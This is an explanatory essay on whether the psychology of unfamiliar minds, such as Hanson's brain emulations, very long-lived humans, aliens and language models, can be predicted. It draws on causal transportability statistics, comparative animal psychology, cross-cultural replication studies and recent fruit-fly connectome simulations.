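# Predicting the psychology of minds far outside human experience, and when speculation about them is warranted

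## Which minds are in question, and what one would want to know about them

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have made detailed predictions about minds that nobody has ever met, such as humans who live for centuries, human brains copied into computers, artificial intelligences and intelligent aliens. Some have even predicted how many hours these minds would work and how they would regard their own deaths. Other writers say that nobody can know such things.

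The economist Robin Hanson has been at the centre of one such dispute for three decades. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they learn to design a human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. He argued that economics and Darwinian evolution show fairly clearly how a society of such copies would develop. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the argument into a book covering topics from wages to swearing. He assumes that the technology is cheap and applies standard theories from the physical and social sciences to the resulting world. The Foresight Institute's *The Age of EM* (2026) is a recording of a recent talk in which he presents the scenario.

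Many reviewers accepted the computing but objected to the social science. Hanson collected their objections in *Social Science Critics*. Jonathan Cowie, who comes from the biological sciences, thought that findings about living people do not carry over to what is in effect machine code. Rafal Smigrodzki expected the copies to redesign their own minds, after which research on humans would be of little use in understanding them. J Storrs Hall suspected that Hanson had ruled out such redesign so that all the existing studies would still apply. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, doubted that our understanding of human nature is robust enough to support such predictions at all. In *Finale*, the book's last chapter, Hanson reports that readers of his drafts complained that nobody can foresee the social behaviour of creatures substantially smarter than we are.

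Hanson replies that if that last complaint were right, social scientists would be worse at predicting clever people than at predicting everyone else, which he thinks is false. He answers the other complaints by saying that most social science theory is not so fragile. Economic theory works reasonably well for rich and poor countries, and for people who lived thousands of years ago. Its formal models describe agents who are perfectly selfish and rational and never forget anything. He argues that if a theory about such alien creatures can apply to us, it can plausibly apply to copies of us.

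This argument works better for some predictions than for others. A model with unrealistic agents can get prices right because prices do not depend much on what the agents are like inside. Its success is not evidence about affection or boredom, because the model leaves them out. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made a similar distinction. He expected economics to describe extraterrestrials when we meet them, but did not expect them to form couples or enjoy leisure.

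Some readers took positions in between. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, welcomed the use of social science but found some of the extrapolations strained. For the claim that the copies would still gain from crowding into cities, for instance, Hanson cites a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, lists about twenty predictions about the copies' values and then advises readers to let them shift probabilities by single percentage points at most. (He had a harder task in mind than Hanson's, since he wanted to apply the predictions to other civilizations as well.)

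It is hard to say who is right about "such minds" in general, because the answer depends on which mind one means and what one wants to know about it.

### Uploads and subjective time

An *upload* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Other writers call it a brain emulation, which Hanson shortens to "em". Uploading is like running an old program unchanged on a new computer by making the new computer imitate the old one. A programmer could instead study what the program does and write a new one, but imitation works even if the programmer has no idea how the old program does its job, as Hanson explains in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

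Hanson's 1994 essay describes how to upload a human brain in two steps. Researchers first learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes its state in response to the units around it. Then they take one person's brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. This would require cheap computing, very fine brain scans and good models of every kind of brain cell. No human upload exists, and Hanson told Scientific American that none of the three requirements had been met yet.

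If an upload did exist, it would start out with the person's memories and habits, but it could run at a different speed from a brain. *Subjective time* is time as the mind in question experiences it. An upload running at *k* times the speed of the original brain would experience *k* × *t* years of subjective time in *t* calendar years. John Walker gives examples in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016). At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through a century in about a month, and at a million times, in about an hour. At a thousandth of human speed, one subjective week would take about nineteen years.

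Running faster would change the situation in which an upload makes its choices, even if its character stayed the same. Hanson points out that to a fast upload, computers would seem slower, the Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take longer to cross it, and interest rates would look smaller. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would wait a thousand subjective years for one year's interest.

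An upload is also a file, so its owner can save it. If the hardware is destroyed, the owner can start the saved version on another machine, and the upload loses only what it experienced since the last save. In Hanson's book, uploads can afford a save at least every five subjective minutes. The owner can also start the saved version while the first is still running. This produces two minds with the same memories, and their experiences diverge from then on.

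### What counts as a prediction about a mind

The predictions that matter here concern dispositions. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to feel, choose or act in a certain way under given conditions. In an example from Hanson, two uploads with the same information make opposite choices because their dispositions differ. Each can make a copy of itself for a risky venture that could earn a lot of money, but the copy will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. One upload refuses because she sees that outcome as death, while the other agrees because to him it is like forgetting a party at which he drank too much.

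One would want to know, among other things, whether an unfamiliar mind fears its own end, how much it will give up now for something later, whether its copies can trust it, whether it tires of what it used to love, and whether it can still change its mind.

Knowing a mind's dispositions takes much less than knowing its future. Walker writes that we cannot imagine what uploads would accomplish or choose to do over thousands or millions of subjective years, and he is probably right. But we might still know their dispositions, just as most people know that a certain friend is cautious without being able to say what that friend will be doing in ten years.

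### Experience and behaviour

Walker also calls much of *The Age of Em* "highly speculative", partly because, he says, we know nothing about the experience of living as an upload. This combines two questions that are better treated separately.

One question about such minds is what it is like to be one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this question its best-known form in 1974, when he asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by echolocation, a sense that humans lack, and Nagel argued that even a complete objective description of a bat would leave out how the world seems to the bat. The other question is how the mind would tend to choose and act. Ignorance of its inner life is much less of an obstacle to answering this question. Zoologists can predict a good deal about when bats hunt and where they roost without having settled Nagel's question.

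One can try to predict a mind's behaviour, which is the subject here, without deciding whether the mind is conscious. Hanson separated the two questions in 1994. He wrote that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but that it must act as if it feels, since by assumption it acts like the original brain. Elsewhere in his review, Walker declines to worry about consciousness, which he says he cannot define or observe, but he still predicts that someone who knows Bob well could not tell Bob from a newly started "Em-Bob" in conversation.

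The word "feel" in the definition of a disposition needs the same treatment. For prediction, fear is a state that makes a mind avoid certain things, attend to threats and say that it is afraid. This leaves open whether there is also something it is like to be in that state. But a mind's beliefs about consciousness matter for prediction, because they can change what it does. An upload who is convinced that her copy will not really be *her* may refuse to make one, whether or not she is right.

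The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that Hanson had kept to this neutral position. Writing at Econlib (2016), he agreed that one can describe what role artificial intelligence will play without settling the philosophy of mind. But he thought Hanson tacitly assumed throughout his analysis that uploads are just as human as anyone else. As evidence, he cited the space given to biological humans, which was only about 2 per cent of the book, when he thought a real agnostic would have given them half. Hanson replied, also at Econlib, that these were complaints about language and emphasis. Caplan may be right about what Hanson believes, but his objection concerns whose lives deserve coverage. A forecast of how uploads would behave is no less likely to come true because its author also thinks they are people. Consciousness matters a great deal to the ethical question of how one ought to treat such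 minds.

### Six kinds of mind

The minds people make predictions about vary greatly in how similar they are to living humans. The table starts with the most similar.

| Mind | What it shares with living humans | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A human who lives for centuries | It has a human brain and body and grew up among people. | It lacks the short life within which psychologists have observed every human motive. |
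| An exact copy of a brain | It starts with one person's memories, habits and emotional make-up. | It has no natural body, and it need not live one life at one speed. |
| Copies that others have selected and edited | They descend from human brains. | They are no longer typical, since they come from an unusual few and someone may have altered them. |
| A system trained on human writing, such as the language model behind a chatbot | It has absorbed an enormous record of how people describe their thoughts and choices. | It has no human brain and no childhood, and natural selection did not shape it. |
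| An evolved alien | Natural selection shaped its ancestors, who had to survive with limited resources. | It shares no ancestor with us and no culture. |
| An arbitrary goal-seeking machine, drawn from anywhere in the "space of possible minds" | It wants something and has limited means of getting it. | It need not have anything else in common with us. |

The order is rough, because copies could in principle end up much further down the table. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, criticises Hanson for keeping his uploads too human. Alexander expects that employers would tune the uploads' brains with the equivalent of stimulants and take control of their reward centres, until the workers thought about nothing except the task. Such an upload may have less in common with a living person than a chatbot does, even though it began as an exact copy of a person.

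The order also depends on the disposition in question. A language model has learned from human culture but did not evolve, while an alien would have evolved without our culture. Human behavior is probably a better guide to how the language model will phrase an apology. It may be a better guide to whether the alien will avoid injury, because ancestors that did not care about injury would have left few descendants. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a mind has whatever produces a particular tendency in us than whether it is "like us" overall.

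### Two variables inside "lifespan"

Several of these minds could live for a very long time, and writers often predict how a long lifespan would affect them. "Lifespan" covers both a mind's *time horizon*, which is how much longer it expects to live, and its *accumulated experience*, which is how much it has already lived through and learned. Accumulated experience does not include physical ageing of the mind's body or hardware.

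A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books complains that people who hope to abolish death do not consider that endless life might bring boredom and despair, or that someone safe from old age and sickness will eventually die by accident or violence. The boredom would come from having already lived a long time, but someone might start worrying about a fatal accident at twenty, because that worry is about the life still ahead.

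In ordinary humans, the effects of years lived and expected years remaining are hard to separate, because each year lived reduces the expected remainder by most of a year. The body also wears out over the same period. An eighty-year-old therefore differs from a thirty-year-old in at least three ways, and a simple comparison of the two people cannot show which of these explains a difference in behaviour.

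Uploads would break the link between how long a mind remembers living and how long it expects to live. Some workers in Hanson's book are copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end by its close. Such a copy might remember fifty years of life and expect a few more hours. A saved version of a thirty-year-old, restarted on reliable hardware, might remember thirty years and expect thousands more. Speed also matters, because a mind's remaining life has to be counted in subjective time. An upload running at a thousandth of human speed on a computer that will last another twenty years has about a subjective week to live.

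A long past and a long future can also have opposite effects on the same disposition, such as willingness to learn a new trade. A long future makes learning more worthwhile because there is more time to use the skill, but a long past may make learning harder. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, and he expects uploads to stop being competitive with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. This is an extrapolation, as nobody has observed a mind of that age. In 1994 he raised the possibility that uploads go mad or lose the ability to learn after some hundreds or thousands of subjective years. If so, he suggested, people might invest in training only the backups saved before some critical age. An upload restarted from one of those backups would lack the experience accumulated since it was saved, but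 would still have a long future.

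## Carrying a finding from known minds to unknown ones

Every prediction about an upload, an alien or a person aged 500 starts from minds that people have observed. The minds researchers studied are the *source*, and the minds to which someone wants to apply the finding are the *target*. Doctors and policymakers also apply findings from a source to a target when they use a trial in one city to guide decisions in another. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when doing so is justified.

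### Reweighting a finding for a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. The natural remedy is to take the Los Angeles result for each age group and average again, using New York's mix of ages:

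P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, and *z* is age, the characteristic on which the populations differ. *P* is a probability in the source and *P*\* is a probability in the target. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter gives people the treatment. (People who choose a treatment may differ from those who do not.) P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among treated people of age *z* in the source, and P\*(z) is the share of the target population that is that age. Multiplying these two numbers for each age and adding up the results (Σ_z) gives P\*(y | do(x)), the probability of the outcome in the target if everyone there received the treatment.

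Suppose, to take an invented example, that an employer offers workers a bonus for learning a new trade, and that an experiment gives these results:

| | Young workers | Old workers |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol when offered the bonus | 60% | 20% |
| Enrol without it | 20% | 10% |

The bonus raises enrolment by 40 percentage points among the young and by 10 among the old. If 80 per cent of the workers in the experiment were young, the average effect was 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points. If only 30 per cent of the workers at another firm are young, the predicted effect there is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 points, a little over half of what the experiment found.

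The formula is right only if young workers at the new firm respond as young workers did in the experiment, and old workers as old workers did. Pearl and Bareinboim show that data on *x*, *y* and *z* may not be enough to settle whether an assumption like this is true. In another version of their example, nobody has recorded age, and *z* is language proficiency, which correlates with age but has no effect on how the treatment works. If New Yorkers score differently only because they learn languages earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, but if they score differently because they are older, the result needs adjusting. The data can look identical in both cases, so one has to know what caused the difference between the cities.

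Age may be a stand-in for whatever makes young workers enrol more often. A worker's past, remaining future and physical condition all change with age, and any of the three might be the reason. Reweighting by age would give a meaningless answer for an upload that remembers fifty years and will stop running tonight.

Reweighting also cannot correct some differences even when *z* is the right variable. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that populations can differ in how common a characteristic is, in how it changes the effect, and in whether the causal path from treatment to outcome exists at all. Reweighting corrects only the first of these. In one of his examples, extra tuition makes schooling more effective in one population because it helps students review their classwork. In the other population, classmates look down on students who need extra tuition, and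 those students lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would then move the prediction in the wrong direction.

For a finding to carry over, the source and target need a *shared mechanism*, meaning a causal process that produces a disposition in the source and is also present in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causal processes at work and mark each one that might differ between the two populations. Nothing learned in the source carries over if every process is marked, but a finding may carry over if some are unmarked, depending on which ones.

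They also remark that researchers prefer citing threats to generalization over stating the assumptions that would permit it, because citing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. Some of the dispute about Hanson's book fits this description. Critics who say that findings about people do not apply to machine code are citing a threat. Their objection would be easier to assess if they named a process that people have and uploads would lack. When Hanson appeals to the success of economics, he does not name the processes that people and uploads would share either.

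### When the source has no cases like the target

The formula requires a result for every value of *z* that occurs in the target. If some people in the target are 500 years old, it requires the probability that a 500-year-old enrols when offered the bonus. Nobody of that age has taken part in an experiment, so there is no result to reweight. Statisticians call the missing condition *positivity*, which requires every relevant kind of case in the target to have some chance of appearing in the source.

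Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested what researchers can do when positivity fails. They used data from a real trial that compared two kinds of text message, one offering a home test for sexually transmitted infections and the other inviting people to a walk-in clinic. They deleted all the women, leaving 1,016 men, and tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic where 57 per cent of patients were women. Because they still had the women's results, they could check their predictions.

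One option was to answer the question for men only, which gives the clinic no guidance about most of its patients. Another was to ignore gender and let the men stand in for the women. As estimates for the whole clinic, both answers were too high, because the home tests had worked better among men. The researchers also tried adding a separate model of how women would differ, based on information from outside the male data. When this information was accurate, the answer nearly matched the one from the full data, though it was less precise. When they reversed the direction of the difference between men and women, the answer was again too high. (The "accurate" information came from the deleted women themselves. The exercise therefore shows how useful good outside information would be, but not how to find it.)

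Zivich and colleagues note that ignoring gender is mathematically the same as adding a model in which gender makes exactly zero difference. Someone who treats a 500-year-old as an eighty-year-old "until we know better" is likewise speculating, by assuming with great confidence that the extra 420 years make no difference. Allowing for a range of possible differences would be more honest. When Zivich and colleagues did this, their estimate became less precise, but the home tests still did better.

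One can also calculate the best and worst cases without modelling the missing group. Suppose a tenth of the workers at the second firm are 500 years old and the formula is right for the rest. If none of the very old workers enrol, the enrolment rate with the bonus is 0.9 × 32, or about 29 per cent. If all of them enrol, it is about 39 per cent. That range is still a useful forecast. But if the whole workforce is 500 years old, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, and the experiment does not narrow it.

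When the missing cases lie beyond one end of a scale, as they do with age, extending the observed trend can give the wrong answer. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) includes a simulation in which this happens because the trend changes outside the observed range, and nobody could have detected the change from the observed data. Filling the gap requires a model of the mechanism. For a 500-year-old, that means a model of what makes people willing to learn and how five centuries would affect it.

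### The extrapolator's circle

It is not obvious how researchers could know that such a model fits the target. To justify carrying a finding over, they need to know that the source and the target share the relevant mechanism. But if they knew the target's mechanism, they could get the answer from the target alone and would not need the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book at length.

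One response is to assume that the target works like the source unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this rule makes extrapolation easiest when we know least, because someone who knows almost nothing about the target will know of no relevant differences. The rule would allow almost any claim about aliens.

Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source, then compare source and target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Experiments had shown that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but had not found this in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but, as Khosrowi explains, many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. An experiment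 on humans would have been unethical, so researchers had to find out whether humans resemble rats or mice in this respect.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice made the poison harmless very effectively. The poison also produced the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory as in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude, without following the whole process in a living person, that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

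Steel also recommends comparing steps late in the process, through which any effect has to pass. If rats and humans differed at an earlier step in a way that mattered, the later steps should differ too. Researchers can therefore use a few observations of the target in place of many they cannot make. This avoids the circle, but it requires some access to the target.

Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much with prediction. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder, because neither the policy nor its effects exist yet, and there may be no late step to inspect. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer cannot show in such cases whether two populations are similar enough, and he suggests that economists also consider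 qualitative evidence.

The difficulty is greater still for minds that do not exist. Nobody can inspect an upload's mechanism, but forecasters can stipulate it, because an upload is by definition a model that behaves as a particular brain would. The prediction then becomes a *conditional forecast*, which describes what would follow if a stated assumption held but leaves open whether it will hold. The circle returns as the engineering question of whether a given machine meets the definition. Forecasters have no such definition for aliens. Language models already exist, so researchers can compare them with people directly.

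### Common ancestry and animal minds

Psychologists who study animals have argued about this kind of inference for more than a century. They can watch what a chimpanzee does, but they disagree about when they may explain it in the terms they would use for a person.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005) that common ancestry makes a shared trait more likely to have a shared cause. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both comfort distressed companions, and that their common ancestor did too. If the same mental process produces the behaviour in both species, it could have evolved once and persisted. If the processes differ, at least one lineage must have replaced the process while keeping the behaviour. Biologists who reconstruct family trees generally prefer the history with fewer changes, a principle known as cladistic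 parsimony.

This argument is stronger for closer relatives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a 50 per cent chance of having some mental trait, and each descendant species has the trait with probability 0.9 if the ancestor had it and 0.1 if not. Before we know anything about either species, the chance that chimpanzees have the trait is 50 per cent. Learning that humans have it raises that chance to 82 per cent. For a species that separated from us much longer ago, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4, because more has changed on both sides. Learning that humans have the trait would then raise the chance only from 50 to 52 per cent.

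The argument from shared ancestry provides no evidence about a mind that has no common ancestor with us. An alien might still resemble us through convergent evolution, in which similar conditions produce similar traits in unrelated lineages, but that needs a separate argument. The ancestry argument is also weak for traits that arose in humans after the two lineages separated. It does show why the same behaviour can be better evidence in one mind than in another. If a chimpanzee and a chatbot both act as if they were afraid, common ancestry gives us a reason to suspect that the chimpanzee's behaviour has an inherited cause it shares with ours, and we have no such reason for the chatbot.

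The best-known rule in this field, *Morgan's canon*, is more cautious. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Many readers have taken this as a rule in favour of simple explanations. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, a paper on the rule's history, describes this as a misreading that goes back to the 1890s. Following the canon for the sake of simplicity is also doubtful advice, because the lower explanation is not always the simpler one. A single capacity for reasoning may explain an animal's behaviour more simply than twenty separate reflexes.

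The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another reading, on which the canon guards against a bias. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits to something that is not human, whether or not the attribution is correct. People do this readily, so on this reading researchers must rule out the basic explanations before they accept a human-like one. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick lists several of the canon's many critics, including Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal, but notes that it still has a strong hold on the field.

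De Waal thought that the field worried too much about anthropomorphism and too little about the opposite error. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting, before looking at the evidence, the idea that animals have human-like traits or that humans have animal-like ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin* reports some of his examples of shared emotion, including a gorilla that laughs when tickled and a vole that comforts its distressed mate. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, that anthropomorphism helps more the closer a species is to us, and that its risks grow with distance. The ancestry calculation gives the same pattern.

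De Waal is right that refusing human terms is not a neutral position, at least when the aim is prediction. A forecaster who declines to attribute anything like fear to an upload will expect it to take risks that the original person would have avoided, and that expectation needs as much support as the opposite one. Morgan's canon may still be a good rule for deciding what to publish about an animal we can keep testing, because further experiments can correct an overcautious answer. For a mind that nobody can test yet, it is better to estimate how probable the shared cause is than to pick a default.

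### How far findings carry among living people

All living humans have recent common ancestors and much the same kind of brain. If psychological findings often failed to carry over from one human population to another, they would be unlikely to apply to minds less like ours.

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticized psychologists for routinely making claims about human beings in general from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, very often American undergraduates. They reviewed studies that compared populations, found substantial differences in the results, and argued that WEIRD participants were often unusual by world standards. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) gives visual perception, the sense of fairness and cooperation as examples of traits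 on which they stand out.

Some of these differences may be shallower than they look. In economic games, participants typically decide how to divide money with someone else. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people in different societies may play differently because they understand the situation differently. One person might take the money for a gift and another for a wage, for instance, though both have the same ideas about how to share gifts and wages. If so, the disposition carries over from one society to another, but a forecaster who didn't know how the participants saw the game would still get their behaviour wrong. An upload dividing money with its own copy might also see the situation in a way that no experiment has covered.

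Later projects measured the variation directly by having many laboratories run the same experiments. *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each experiment. Fifteen of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard, and results differed little between the more and less WEIRD cultures. The size of an effect depended more on which effect was being tested than on who took part or where.

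The agreement between populations is encouraging for anyone who wants to carry findings over, but part of it may come from findings that did not hold up, because an effect that does not exist will be absent everywhere. The result counts against the idea that human psychology changes completely from one culture to the next. It does not refute Henrich and colleagues on fairness or visual perception, since a set of 28 findings can be stable on the whole while other traits vary a great deal. A more basic problem for forecasters is that nearly half of the original findings could not be relied on even for people much like the original participants.

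In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two similar projects to test the kind of adjustment that the transport formula describes. Their data covered 25 hypotheses and 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the result at the other, after adjusting for participants' characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Each prediction was a range that should have contained the true result 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less often. Sometimes they did worse than ranges calculated without adjustment, because the adjusted method understated the uncertainty. In one of the projects, the organisers had invited laboratories because they expected the original findings to hold for the people there, but the sites still differed in ways that the recorded characteristics did not explain.

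Jin and colleagues also found that, when measured on a common scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the difference in their participants' recorded characteristics. Sites that differed more in recorded characteristics also tended to differ more in unrecorded ways. Researchers can therefore use the recorded differences to estimate how wrong they might be about the rest, and the ranges calculated this way were reliable and still narrow enough to be useful.

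Jin and colleagues limit this result to cases where laboratories try to do the same thing and differ through many small accidents. They warn that it may fail if one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people. Most of the minds considered here differ from living people far more than middle-aged people differ from students, and some of the differences would be deliberate. For example, an employer who copies only the most productive uploads selects for the dispositions a forecaster wants to predict.

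## Predicting an exact copy of a human brain

An exact copy of a human brain should be the easiest of these minds to predict, since a machine counts as an upload only if it behaves as the original brain would. It is less clear whether anyone could build one, and how much we know about the original brain.

### The argument from fidelity

The case for prediction takes only a few steps. At any moment each small unit of a brain is in some state, and what it does next depends on that state and on the signals that reach it from other units and from the senses. For a single unit,

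s(t + 1) = f(s(t), u(t))

where *s*(*t*) is the unit's state at time *t*, *u*(*t*) stands for the signals reaching it, and *f* is the rule by which it responds. Suppose a model starts with every unit in the state that a scanner found, and has the same connections, the same rules and the same input from the senses. After one step, every unit in the model is in the same state as its counterpart in the brain. It therefore sends the same signals, so the states match after the next step as well, and so on. Some of the units control the muscles of speech, which means that the model says what the original would have said.

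A real model would only approximate the rules, and small errors in a network can grow. Hanson expects a "good enough" model of each unit to reproduce the brain's general behaviour, but not every detail, because brain states are stable against small disturbances. This is plausible for dispositions, since friends still recognize a person after a bad night's sleep or a glass of wine, both of which disturb the brain a good deal. Two runs of the same upload might both be shy even if they answered a question in different words.

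The model also needs the right starting state. *killed by bad philosophy* describes an imagined surgical patient whose doctor plans to cool the brain to 10 °C, which stops the neurons signalling to each other. The doctor cites research on animals and expects the patient to wake up as if from ordinary anaesthesia. If that is right, memory and character survive in the brain's physical structure while the signalling is stopped, so a scanner would not need to record electrical activity.

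A scan would still have to record the right structure. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Kent points out that nobody knows whether a description of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how a human brain works, and that emulation assumes some finite set of features accounts for all of human behaviour. Hanson's 1994 essay offers a reply to part of this. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a good enough model should exist, although it may be hard to find. But this leaves open how much detail the model needs. If someone's temper depends on molecules inside each cell that the scan doesn't record, the emulation will have a different temper.

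### What worm and fly models have reproduced

Neuroscientists are working on this question in much smaller brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it did not. The fidelity argument applies only to emulations. We have little reason to trust even a good simulation in situations where nobody has compared it with the original.

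Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete *connectomes*, maps of every neuron and the synapses between them, exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Connectomes also leave out how strongly and how fast neurons respond. Recordings of brain activity can supply some of this information, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

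Worm models now reproduce some basic behaviours in simulated bodies. A model of the fly's brain alone predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Then, in 2026, researchers ran fly connectomes that include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, in simulated bodies.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 model neurons. They kept the settings of the earlier brain model and did not train the network. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists know from living flies. For example, sugar on the mouthparts should activate a neuron that extends the proboscis, and a bitter taste should prevent this. Seven pathways passed outright, including these two. The earlier model's developers had chosen its one free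 setting so that sugar would have this effect, so the success with sugar is less impressive. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of the target neuron's input. Some of the failures had a clear cause. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump partly through electrical junctions, which the connectome does not record. In the model, it had no effect on the jump muscle's neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand.

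In a simulated body, the fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources in nine arenas, while a network with shuffled connections reached 18 per cent. The fly's ability to find food did not come from the wiring alone, because the researchers had written the rule for turning. This rule compared the strength of the odour on the left and right. The network supplied a number, the *valence*, that determined how strongly the fly turned towards the odour or away from it. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments test how the wiring produces this number and do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

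In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the set-up to find out how much depended on the number. The table shows how many of the 32 sources the fly reached on average.

| | Intact network | Shuffled network | Network without its odour-learning centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| The experimenter fixes the valence at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, which had reached about 30, but the pattern was the same until Muñoz Arias fixed the valence. After that, even badly damaged networks found the food. With the turning rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk.

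In his own experiments, Muñoz Arias used connectomes from a female and a male fly. With either connectome, the model fly extended its proboscis to sugar in every run and had a reflex that resisted a push on a leg joint. But it couldn't hold its body upright or coordinate its six legs, and in free flight it tipped over within a quarter of a second. It walked and flew only after he added separate controllers, which the network could then steer. He suggests that the model might be missing several things, including the true strengths of the synapses, most of the electrical junctions, and the chemicals that change how neurons respond.

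None of this refutes the fidelity argument, because the fly models do not meet its conditions. It does show that a model built from a map of nearly every connection can reproduce a reflex and still fail to reproduce walking. An upload would also have to capture a particular person, and these models have not been tested on whether they capture a particular fly. The two connectomes differed in several ways (only the male network backed away from a touch on the antenna), partly because of gaps in the data and partly because of real differences in wiring. To test whether a model has captured an individual, researchers would need recordings from the same animal whose brain they later mapped, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that such data are exceptionally rare.

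Lifelike behaviour can also be misleading. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a model with the fly's own connectome built into the body's controller. Minnick and colleagues argue that once researchers fit a model's parameters, they can no longer tell how much of its behaviour is due to the wiring alone. Similarly, if engineers had adjusted a supposed upload of Bob until it talked like him, a conversation with it would be poor evidence that they had copied him.

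### After the first minute

Suppose a woman who cares about strangers uploads an exact copy of her brain. The copy will care about strangers when it wakes up, which is about as safe as predictions about unfamiliar minds get. It could lose this trait in the first minute only if a minute of the same experiences would have changed the original too.

People who worry about uploads tend to worry about the millionth minute of subjective time, almost two years in. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would get there in about 17 hours. By then, the upload may have had experiences that no human has had.

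An upload becomes different from its original because it has different experiences, just as people change when they emigrate or switch careers. Copying alone does not cause the difference. In Kent's thought experiment, many copies of a woman called Alice run on isolated computers with the same simulated surroundings and the same random numbers, and they all live exactly the same life.

In one sense, the fidelity argument still holds years after the copy is made. If the model also copies the way experience changes a brain, then after ten years the upload will be what the original would have become after the same ten years. This condition is hard to meet, and a short test would not reveal a failure. Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated fly a learning rule and punished it six times in the presence of an odour. All 20 simulated flies had reached the source of the odour before the punishment,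 and none did afterwards. But flies punished *without* the odour also learned to avoid it. About two thirds of the cells that should respond to particular odours were firing all the time, so the network could not link the punishment to a particular odour. The flies learned correctly only after the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. A human upload with a similar fault might seem normal to its family on the first day and become phobic within a month.

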